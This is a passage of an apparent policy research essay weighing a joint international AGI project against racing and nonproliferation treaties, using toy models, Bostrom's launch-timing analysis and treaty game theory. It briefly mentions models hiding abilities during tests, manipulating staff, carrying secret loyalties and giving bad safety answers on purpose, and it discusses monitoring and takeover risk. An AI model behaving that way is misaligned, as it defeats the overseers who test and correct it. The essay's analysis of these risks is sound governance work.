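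MacAskill, writing for Forethought in 2026, replies that an international coalition would constrain each of its members. Every country would fear being overpowered by the others, so each would insist on checks. One check in his plan is the allies' shared veto over major decisions. A would-be dictator would also need the cooperation of several democratic leaders, few of whom want dictatorship.

This is a good argument against a purely American project but a weaker one against several regulated companies, and MacAskill himself lists concentration of power as a disadvantage of a joint project compared with that arrangement. The veto also depends on members knowing what they are voting on. A secret loyalty would not appear in the design they approved, so the allies would need their own experts inside the project as well as votes on its board.

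In a US-China lab, each government could block the other, which might stop either from dominating the world. This veto would do less to protect the two countries' own citizens, because both governments could gain from using the system to control them. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would instead spread power across more companies and countries.

Whether a merger is worth the added risk of concentrated power depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose a merger cuts the risk of a takeover by a quarter but adds five percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, the merger removes only two points and makes the world less safe, but if it starts at 40%, the merger removes ten points and is worthwhile. Forethought's researchers put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, so readers who are more worried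 about misalignment could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger.

### Mistakes that the race models leave out

In the five-lab example, a merger reduced the chance of a wrong release from 41% to 10%. It could fall to 1% if two independent teams, each with a 10% chance of error, both had to approve the release. But if the teams used the same tests, read the same reports and answered to the same manager, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance could stay close to 10%. The merged project therefore needs independent reviewers to get the full benefit of making only one decision.

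Independent reviewers may be hard to find once everyone has joined the project. Outside bodies now do some of the reviewing. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the British government's AI Security Institute tested three Anthropic models, including an early version of Opus 4.5 before its release. Under MacAskill's plan, Britain would be a founder, so the institute would be reviewing a project that its own government partly owned.

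*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that Plan A's open publication would preserve outside checks. AI systems from different companies and countries would also monitor each other. A project with one base model would have to monitor it with the same model or a closely related one, which might have the same hidden flaw.

Forethought also warns that teams inside a merged project might race each other. A team that gets a result first might win more compute or have its design chosen for the next model. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisations to favour people who give less cautious safety assessments unless strong rules prevent it. Still, a manager can order two teams to slow down together, whereas two companies would need a law or an agreement to do so.

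Larger training runs are probably a more serious danger. Goldstein and Salib write in Lawfare that their joint lab could quickly gather the world's largest stock of compute. MacAskill wants runs up to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If the compute in the largest runs were tripling every year, a run ten times larger would arrive about 25 months early. Any dangerous capabilities it brought would also arrive early, when researchers had done less work on controlling them.

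A big jump also makes surprises more likely. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A tenfold increase passes three of OpenAI's testing points. The project could pause training to test the model, but each pause would slow it down.

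### Safeguards for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to set out seven safeguards in case it does. The most important ones give people the power to stop the project.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated senior colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from higher up, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision on whether to resume. The president could also order a halt.

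Congress would give the board legal authority, and a model could not move to the next stage without a supermajority vote of the board. The board would vote before and after the first phase of training, before staff used the model for research, and before the model gained access to more systems or data. Each time, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If they could not, the project would have to wait.

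Other safeguards would help the board get honest information. One team would audit the project's safety work while another estimated the risk of catastrophe. Employees could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. A separate intelligence division would track China's progress, because the people building the system might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists accepted extra risks partly because they misjudged how far along Germany and the Soviet Union were.

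The remaining safeguards are a programme to develop ways to verify international agreements and a limit on how much AI systems may speed up research. If AI systems made research 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours overseeing it.

Nobody has tried these safeguards together in an AI project, but some have worked elsewhere. Workers at any Toyota factory can stop the production line if they see a problem. In its first year, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Dissent channels have a weaker record, because fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using them. They also achieve little if managers can ignore the warnings, as executives apparently did when OpenAI employees warned them about poor monitoring in 2026. That is a good reason to give staff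 the power to stop a run.

The harder problem is knowing when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that researchers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and that many tests measure abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe. Models may also hide their abilities during tests. A board could follow every procedure and still approve a dangerous system because the evidence was misleading.

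Hastings-Woodhouse therefore expects that strict use of the safeguards would delay AGI until the science improves. A joint project that accepted the delay could be much safer than a race, but it would not be faster. If the project relaxed the rules to meet a deadline, it would lose much of the protection that was supposed to justify the merger.

### Building carefully or holding back

A nonproliferation agreement avoids most of these problems for as long as it holds, because nobody builds the dangerous system. A joint project still builds it. To compare them, let *b* be the chance that the agreement breaks down and the race resumes, and let *r* be the chance of catastrophe in that race. If the agreement holds until developers can proceed more safely, the chance is *e*. If a joint project goes ahead now, it is *j*. The joint project is safer when

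*j* < *br* + (1 − *b*)*e*, or equivalently *b* > (*j* − *e*)/(*r* − *e*).

Suppose *r* is 40%, *j* is 15% and *e* is 5%. The joint project is then safer only if the agreement has more than a 29% chance of breaking down. These numbers are guesses, but the formula shows that the joint project is more likely to be safer if the agreement is fragile, or if researchers learn so little by waiting that *e* is nearly as high as *j*. If *e* equals *j*, even a small chance of breakdown makes the joint project safer.

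A nonproliferation agreement would probably weaken over time, because better algorithms and chips would steadily make a limit on training compute less effective. Unless the agreement led to a safer way of building superintelligence, it would last only until somebody cheated.

Somebody must also decide when a nonproliferation agreement should end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set specific conditions for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Governments could ask a council of experts, but they might reject its answer. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for going further. The organisation would face the same gaps in the evidence as the board of a joint project, but it would have more time to fill them, and mistakenly waiting would be easier to reverse than mistakenly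 building.

Governments could also use extra time to prepare for dangers other than misalignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that several catastrophic risks, including deliberate misuse, would remain even if AGI did what its developers wanted. Much of the work to prepare for those risks doesn't require a more capable model.

### Does safety research need frontier systems?

Some AI companies have long argued that safety researchers need the most capable models. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, a ban would stop much safety research, and a joint project would have an important advantage.

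The most direct evidence comes from *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, which used an AI model to judge whether the main result of each of 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 depended on frontier systems. The model could score 477 of them.

| Group | Frontier systems not needed | Helpful but not necessary | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored works | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
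| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Works from frontier labs | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Works from other known institutions | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Researchers rarely needed frontier systems, even for the most cited work, but how much those systems helped varied by field. None of the 43 works on theory depended on frontier systems or gained much from them, and the same was true of 86.5% of the works on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. More capable models strengthened most of the work on testing. The share that needed frontier systems was highest, at 8.9%, in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems that may be trying to evade their overseers, because a weak model can't provide a realistic test of those methods.

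The study checked only ten of the AI model's scores by hand. Five matched exactly and the rest differed by one step, but none of the ten involved work that needed frontier systems. A scoring guide written to favour the companies' view raised the share of such work to only 5%, so the main result seems fairly robust. A bigger weakness is that the study leaves out unpublished research inside the labs, where dependence on frontier systems is probably greatest. It also describes how researchers studied past models, but the important question is whether their methods will work on much more powerful ones.

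The evidence on that question is mixed. *Position* (2025), which proposes that labs release small versions of their frontier models, argues that researchers can develop safety methods on small models and transfer them to large ones. But a lab would have to build each large model before making the small version. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families and found that gains in safety levelled off at around four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Beyond that point, how developers trained a model to behave mattered more than its size. These tests cover safety problems that researchers already know how to measure, so they reveal little about dangers that appear only in much more capable systems.

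*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives more reason for caution. Some trends reverse as models grow, which makes predictions from small models unreliable. Most of the most relevant studies compared only two to five sizes or mixed different model families, and many stopped at 70 billion parameters. Even if a method has an 80% chance of still working on each new generation of models, it has only a 51% chance of working through three. Developers would probably need to retest their methods at each step, which favours advancing slowly over jumping from today's models to superintelligence after a long ban.

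Capable models can also help by doing the research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked in April whether language models could help align their successors. By August, Anthropic had tested AI agents on ten kinds of alignment failure. The agents' best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. More capable agents may do better still. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about problems whose answers people can check by experiment or formal proof. An AI system's answers to conceptual questions are harder to trust, and a misaligned system might give bad answers on purpose.

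These results came from models that already exist, and an agreement could let researchers keep using them. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* says that much safety research already uses models weaker than the best ones because they are cheaper and more convenient, and that a shortage of compute could make this more common as AI automates the work. A ban on more capable systems would therefore probably hinder safety research little in its first few years. It would hinder the research more later, as researchers ran out of things to learn from existing models and needed to test their methods on stronger ones.

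## Under what conditions is a joint project ahead on both counts?

A joint project that puts a larger share of its effort into safety than a racing lab does has a smaller share left for building AGI. It can be both safer and faster only if the gain from pooling is big enough to make up the difference. A small model can show how big the gain must be and which assumptions decide the answer. Its numbers are invented, so it doesn't predict dates.

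### When safety depends on effort

Suppose AGI needs 3.6 units of capability work and 1.6 units of safety work. The leading lab in a race does 1 unit of research a year, and 10% of that is safety work. It completes 0.9 units of capability work a year, so it builds AGI in 4 years. By then it has done 0.4 units of safety work, or 25% of the amount needed.

A joint project does *m* units a year, where *m* is the pooling gain, and has a safety share of 30%. It builds AGI in 3.6/(0.7*m*) years. In that time it does

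0.3*m* × 3.6/(0.7*m*) = 1.54 units

of safety work, which is 96% of the total. The *m* cancels out because a more productive project does more safety work each year but has fewer years to do it in. Pooling therefore doesn't make this project any safer. The higher safety share does that, and the pooling gain pays for it.

The joint project beats the racer to AGI only if 0.7*m* exceeds 0.9, which means *m* must be above about 1.29. The project takes 3.4 years at *m* = 1.5 and 4.7 years at *m* = 1.1. The required *m* rises with the project's safety share.

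| Safety share of joint project | Safety work done when AGI arrives | Pooling gain needed to beat the racer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 56% | 1.13 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.20 |
| 30% | 96% | 1.29 |

The estimated pooling gain, assuming a 20% loss of efficiency, can be above or below 1.29, depending on how strongly research output responds to compute (the exponent *a*). For a merger of the five largest American developers, the gain exceeds 1.29 if *a* is above about 0.38, or above about 0.34 if they also had all the compute that Chinese companies own. But for OpenAI plus all Chinese-owned compute, the gain is only 1.12 even at *a* = 0.75. A lab like OpenSeek would probably be safer than the racer in this model but slower to build AGI.

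A merger also takes time to organise. If this stops work for six months, the required gain rises from 1.29 to 1.47. A one-year stop would raise it to 1.71, and an 18-month stop, as long as the dispute over ITER's site, would raise it to 2.06.

The model also understates how much safety work the leader in a race can draw on, because it counts only the work that the leading lab does itself. Suppose four equal rivals publish some of their safety research, and the leader gets half the benefit of each one's work. The leader then has the equivalent of 0.3 units of safety work a year instead of 0.1, and it reaches AGI with 75% of the safety work done. Publishing would close most of the gap with the joint project without requiring the labs to merge.

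### When safety depends on time

A bigger staff can finish some safety work sooner, but other work can't be sped up this way, because each experiment depends on the result of the last one or because a fault appears only after a system has been running for months. Governments also need time to pass laws and prepare for emergencies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. This threshold can represent the readiness of institutions as well as alignment research.

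Two of the dangers on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list are of this kind. Rapid advances in AI could disrupt one part of society after another until several fail together. People could also gradually give AI systems more power, even if each system does what its users want. A larger safety team inside the laboratory would do little about either, and reaching AGI sooner would leave everyone else less time to adapt.

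Suppose safety takes 5 calendar years and extra staff can't shorten them. The joint project with *m* = 1.5 reaches AGI after 3.4 years, when 69% of that time has passed. The racer reaches it after 4 years, when 80% has passed. The joint project is therefore faster but less ready. It can fix this by waiting until the five years are up, but then it gets safe AGI no earlier than a racer who also waits. Its remaining advantage is that nobody is close behind it, so it is more likely to wait.

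Safety could also require both the 1.6 units of work and the 5 years. The racer is then 25% ready, because it has done too little of the work, and the joint project is 69% ready, because it has had too little time. The joint project is again ahead on both counts, although it still shouldn't launch. It falls behind the racer on safety only if time is the main limit and even a small safety team can make full use of the time available.

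Waiting with a finished AGI may be dangerous even if nobody improves it. If the risk were 3% a year, holding the AGI from 3.4 years to 5 would add a risk of nearly 5%. The project could avoid this by slowing down before it finished. But finishing early helps if researchers can do the last two years of safety work only on the finished AGI. The joint project would then be ready after 5.4 years and the racer after 6.

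### Adding a nonproliferation agreement

Now suppose that rivals agree to hold back, so that AGI takes 12 years and the safety work is complete when it arrives. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting all 12 years is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%.

An agreement that collapses is still better than no agreement. Suppose safety and capabilities work both advance steadily while it lasts, and it fails after six years with half of each done. The race that follows takes two more years to reach AGI and brings the safety work to 63%. On average, across all the years in which the agreement might fail and the chance that it doesn't, about 81% of the safety work is complete when AGI arrives.

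| Pathway | Years to AGI | Ready if safety depends on effort | Ready if safety depends on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.0 | 25% | 80% |
| Joint project, *m* = 1.5 | 3.4 | 96% | 69% |
| Joint project, *m* = 1.1 | 4.7 | 96% | 94% |
| Agreement that lasts | 12.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement that fails after six years | 8.0 | 63% | 100% |

If safety depends on effort, the joint project is on average better prepared than the agreement, and it reaches AGI years earlier. The agreement's yearly chance of collapse would have to fall below 1% for it to match the joint project. If safety depends on time, the agreement is much better. It needs to last only 18 months to push AGI past the fifth year, even if a race follows, and it has a 93% chance of lasting that long.

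This comparison favours the joint project by assuming that it won't collapse. With the same 5% yearly chance of collapse, the project would have an 84% chance of lasting 3.4 years. The comparison also assumes that the race after a collapse goes no faster than the original one. If chips had accumulated during the agreement, AGI could arrive within months of the collapse, with less safety work done.

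### Which kinds of "faster" survive?

If "faster" means reaching the first AGI sooner, the joint project needs a gain above 1.29 to be ahead on both counts, whether safety depends on effort or on time. A nonproliferation agreement can't come out ahead on speed by this measure.

The joint project needs a smaller gain if "faster" means the date when AGI is safe to use. After building AGI, the racer still has 1.2 units of safety work to do. If it stops everything else to do that work, it finishes after 5.2 years. The joint project has the same 5.2 units of total work and finishes in 5.2/*m* years, so any gain above 1 lets it finish first. At *m* = 1.1, it builds AGI eight months later than the racer but has a safe one almost six months earlier. If the racer kept its safety share at 10%, it would finish after 16 years. When safety depends only on time, however, the joint project loses this advantage,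 since every developer has to wait for the same date.

When most people benefit depends on what happens after AGI is built. At *m* = 1.5, the joint project builds AGI only seven months before the racer, and a dispute over access could easily cancel that lead. But a racer might also launch an unsafe AGI and cause a disaster that leaves nobody to benefit.

A large pooling gain is a drawback if the concern is moving too fast through the dangerous stretch. A project that works at a constant rate can reach AGI first only by adding capabilities faster than the racer, including in the last and most dangerous months. To reach AGI first without making those months more dangerous, it has to work faster early on and slow down later. At *m* = 1.5, it could finish all its work in about 3.5 years, about half a year before the racer would reach AGI, and it could use that spare time to slow down.

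### What published comparisons assume

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) compares three broad strategies. Under "Cooperative Development", several developers build AI under national and international rules and prioritize technologies that protect against dangerous AI. Under "Strategic Advantage", the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI labs and tries to get ahead of everyone else. A "Global Moratorium" stops development above some level until it is safer to continue.

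None of these is a joint project between the United States and China. Despite its name, Cooperative Development deliberately avoids putting AI development in one place. Strategic Advantage is closer to a merger but excludes the main rival.

The study examines which strategy is best given how hard alignment is and how soon AI can do any job a person can do remotely. "Easy" alignment means current methods are enough, "moderate" means methods that are still experimental will work, and "very hard" means researchers need fundamentally new ideas or the problem has no solution.

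| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

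These rankings assume that all three strategies are possible, that the reader has no prior preference between them, that good-faith talks with China could succeed, and that regulators could enforce real safety tests. The study calls the lack of a prior preference unrealistic and ranks a moratorium as the hardest of the three to bring about. The table is therefore a guide to what would work best if governments could choose freely.

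Governments also have to choose before they know how hard alignment is. A race could kill everyone if alignment is very hard, which is much worse than the years a moratorium would waste if alignment is easy. So even a modest chance that alignment is very hard could justify a moratorium, unless the moratorium was likely to fail or become permanent.

The study makes a good case for keeping options open. Governments could turn Cooperative Development into a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, but backing out of an arms race would be much harder. A failed moratorium could be worse than none if it mainly slowed the most careful developers. A joint US-China project would probably also be hard to reverse, because each country would leave with most of what the other knew.

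Greenblatt (2025) makes a different comparison in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ordering plans from A to E by how much political and institutional support safety has. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, where hardly anyone is working on the problem. Lifland's estimate for the similar Plan A in *AI 2040* implies a risk of 28%. Both expect more support to help a great deal, but their estimates for the best case differ too much to settle a close comparison between a joint project and a treaty.

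Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, since the better plans need support that may never come. Governments' incentives may also be an obstacle. A mathematical model from RAND compares the advantage a country expects from getting AGI first with the dangers it expects, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. This forecast of governments' behaviour doesn't imply that acceleration would turn out well.

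### How much is speed worth?

A joint project with a small pooling gain would be safer than the racer but a little slower, so its value depends on how much harm the delay does. Bostrom's 2026 paper offers a way to calculate that harm for people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. It makes sense for the patient to wait for a better surgeon, but only for a limited time.

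In his simplest timing model, each person's yearly risk of death before launch is *h*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, so people live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, the risk drops to *h*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400. A launch kills everyone with probability *P*, and safety research reduces *P* at a rate *r*.

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it prevents more deaths from AI than it allows from ordinary causes. The two balance when

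*P* = (*h*<sub>0</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)/(*h*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If research halves the risk every year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is down to 3.4%. If research cuts the risk by only 10% a year, the best time is when it is down to 19%, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saves. Bostrom gives the best waiting times for different starting risks.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
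|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety research is slow but still makes useful progress. If the research is very fast, people soon get most of the benefit, and if it makes almost no progress, they gain little by waiting.

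Some of these results depend on how people value their lives. With a 20% starting risk and a 10% yearly reduction, the best wait is 8 months. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If people also value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries, it rises again to 1.1 years.

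Bostrom's constant death rate makes delay look worse than it is. His model has 2.5% of people dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years, when most people alive today have decades left. With a rate of 0.8%, the best delay in the same example rises from 8 months to about 11 years, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to about 6%.

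The same arithmetic gives the number of deaths the joint project's delay would cause. At *m* = 1.1, the project reaches AGI eight months after the racer. If AGI ended nearly all deaths on the day it arrived, about 42 million people, or 0.5% of everyone alive, would die because of those eight months. The slower project would still be better for people alive now if its extra safety work lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point, or by more than 1.7 points at Bostrom's higher death rate. Going from 25% to 96% of the necessary safety work would surely achieve that unless the risk was tiny to begin with, so missing the 1.29 threshold by a little hardly matters.

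A 12-year nonproliferation agreement would have to lower the chance of extinction by much more, because it delays AGI by 8 years compared with the race. The reduction would have to be about 6 percentage points at the actual death rate, or 18 at Bostrom's. The agreement could easily achieve this if the race was as dangerous as many safety researchers think, but probably not if the race carried a 5% risk.

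Medical progress would lower the risk of people dying while the agreement delays AGI. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. A 50-year delay would then carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does today. An agreement that let researchers keep using AI for medicine could therefore reduce the risk of death from its own delay.

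In another of Bostrom's models, developers test the system as they make it safer and launch when the results look good enough, instead of fixing the date in advance. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps little, though, if the people in charge won't act on the results. Bostrom most favors a pause in which the front-runner uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up.

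### Objections from those who put future generations first

Bostrom had also planned to analyse the interests of future generations but left that for later work. Those interests mattered most in his earlier writing, and counting them completely changes the value of speed.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises the earlier argument, then disputes that it applies to AI. If humanity survives and spreads through space, more than 10<sup>23</sup> people could eventually live. A year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, so on this view the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a quadrillion.

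With stakes this lopsided, the joint project's seven-month lead is worth almost nothing, and only the total chance of a good future matters. The longest delay isn't necessarily best, because an agreement that became a permanent ban might also prevent most of those future lives, and every year of waiting leaves time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On this view, a 12-year agreement is attractive only if it is likely to end with a safe launch. In the small model, the agreement itself has a 54% chance of doing so.

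Readers can reject Bostrom's conclusion without caring about 10<sup>23</sup> hypothetical people. In an online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter argued that counting only present people settles the answer in advance, because the present generation should obviously gamble if AI is the only route to very long life and nothing after that generation matters.

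Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but a government can neglect those future people and still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

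The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that, for a risk that might kill only some people, *P* could stand for the share of the population expected to die. By the simple calculation, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be worthwhile as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's later models give less weight to very long lives, which makes this result less extreme, and he doesn't treat any of his models as a policy recommendation.

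Other commenters pointed out that the models leave out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently. This objection matters more for a joint project than for most of its alternatives, because a joint project would concentrate power. If such a future is worse than extinction, a project that did 96% of its safety work but made permanent tyranny a few percentage points more likely could be a bad choice, however early it finished.

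## Could rivals form a joint project and keep it together?

If a joint project collapses, each member may leave with what the others knew, whereas after a failed agreement to hold back, each side still has only its own research. That shared knowledge could narrow the leader's lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, so a race between former partners could be more dangerous than the race they called off.

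Suppose a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe, and a joint project that holds together carries 15%. If a breakup led to a race with a 60% chance of catastrophe, forming the project would be safer than racing from the start only if the chance of a breakup was below 56%. If the later race carried an 80% chance, the chance of a breakup would have to be below 38%. These figures are guesses, and a breakup might do less harm than they suggest, because the partners might have finished much of the safety work by then. China would also leave with American methods but far less compute, so the two countries might not stay level for long.

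### What each side could offer or threaten

The leading country needs a reason to share, and many Americans see none. Anthropic argues that democracies already lead in compute and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

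America's allies have a small share of compute, but they have other things to bargain with. In Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill suggests they could offer to share the cost, supply researchers who might refuse to help one country dominate the world, and put the project first in line for scarce chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips or sell those machines to China, to close their markets to American AI, or to ban their citizens from working on American projects. MacAskill thinks these threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would still control most decisions.

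He admits that many of the threats are far outside what governments would consider today. They would become more plausible if leaders expected AI to improve itself explosively, since a country left out might then lose all its power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and then sharing the cost would matter more.

China has less to offer, since it has little compute and American labs can already study many of its models. Its main leverage is that it can offer to stop racing or threaten to continue.

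*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models when that would be enough. Two states start with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, doing research reduces a state's payoff by 1 and gives it a probability ν of making a discovery and a probability φ of causing an accident, which reduces both states' payoffs by λ. Each discovery that extends the frontier has a probability θ of being the breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains τ in every period and the loser loses κ. Each ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader knows it, or α/2 per period to each state if both know it.

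The states can race or make a deal. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either side cheats, they race from then on.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. These values produce the middle column below.

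| How far behind the laggard is | Its chance of winning a race | Who would keep to the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | Only the leader |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Both |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Only the laggard |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, the leader would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager call this need for a middling gap the "Goldilocks effect". A deal also requires a high penalty for losing. If the penalty is 1 instead of 4, the leader refuses to share at any gap. No gap makes a deal possible if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough.

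The deal is safer than a race but a little slower. If the states start two discoveries apart, a race takes 23.5 periods on average to reach the breakthrough, while the deal takes 25. But only one state does research under the deal, so the expected number of accidents falls by 47%. The deal gains no speed from pooling researchers in this model, because the laggard's researchers stop work instead of joining the leader's.

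The leader would have to give up more in a joint lab than in the example, where the laggard stays two discoveries behind and accepts that it will lose. OpenSeek would eliminate the gap and share the final breakthrough. The model therefore supports trading technology for restraint, but it doesn't show that a leader would agree to a merger.

Money may not be enough to persuade a laggard to join. If the leader pays the laggard without sharing technology, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal at the start. Forethought's plan has a similar weakness, because it offers shares and restricted model access to countries outside the project, and neither would help them learn to build their own models. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payment works and sharing technology doesn't.

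Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb, including several that could have built one within a decade, refused to accept the ban without getting something in return, so the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances explain part of this restraint, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons. Still, the treaty suggests that leading countries can sometimes get others to hold back by sharing part of a technology, without forming a joint project.

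### A rush before the merger

Talks could intensify the race before ending it. If each country's votes and share of the compute depended on what it contributed, both sides would have a reason to race until the day they signed. The Goldilocks effect gives a country that is far behind another reason, since it may have to catch up before the leader will bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear weapons during the Baruch Plan talks, though they would probably have done so anyway.

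Nobody seems to have measured this effect in AI. It may be small, because the leading companies already have strong reasons to go as fast as they can. Negotiators could reduce it further by basing each side's share on the compute it had before talks began. They could also stop large training runs during the talks, but that would require a nonproliferation agreement before the merger, with the same problems of trust.

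### Cheating, leaks and seizure

Once the project was running, a member could break out by secretly building its own system. Its researchers would know the joint lab's methods, so they could start close to the frontier. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that accepts the leader's technology while secretly doing research. This benefits the laggard in some cases, but not if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or if accidents are very likely or damaging. An accident would also reveal the secret work. A partnership that was stable while AGI seemed distant might therefore fail as AGI came closer. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities can make pacing harder to sustain.

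The leader could cheat too, by keeping its best ideas to itself. In another version of Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to hand one over at regular intervals. Sometimes the leader has nothing new to give, but the laggard can't tell this from cheating, and the deal may collapse even though nobody broke it. A joint lab could have the same problem if one country's researchers contributed little for a year.

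Leaks are hard to prevent because researchers would remember how they had trained the model. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, but that wouldn't stop researchers from taking their knowledge home if the project broke up.

The partners would also have to agree on who could run the finished models, and how many copies each could run. American companies own about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies. Suppose each side put a fifth of its chips into the joint lab and the two countries split those chips equally. China's usable compute would more than double, but the United States would still have about 5.5 times as much. American leaders might think they had given away a great deal, while Chinese leaders might still feel unsafe. The dispute would become more serious once AI systems could do research, because the country running more copies could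 improve its models faster.

The country that hosts the data centres could seize them. The shutdown switches in Forethought's plan would help only if the other founders noticed the seizure in time. A founder might also use a switch by mistake, or to win an argument. If each of the nine founders had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 9%. Such a shutdown would be much better than losing control of AGI to one government, but frequent shutdowns would slow the project somewhat.

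In a US-China lab, each country would probably want some of the data centres on its own soil. Splitting them up would make it harder for either country to seize everything, but easier for either to leave with a working copy of the model.

### What members could check

Outsiders can already check some of what a willing company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

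These evaluators could tell whether a company was keeping its promises about testing, but they couldn't find a laboratory that nobody had told them about. Governments would have to track chips to look for hidden data centres, and even that wouldn't reveal a new algorithm. The July statement on pacing, signed by employees, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the speed of frontier development, Fortune reported.

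A joint project would make some checks easier than they are under a treaty and others harder.

| What members must find out | Treaty that halts frontier training | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone else building frontier AI? | Any such work is a violation | The same for a monopoly; otherwise inspectors must check that no outside lab has overtaken the project |
| Is the permitted work safe? | Inspectors visit from outside | Each member's own staff take part in the work |
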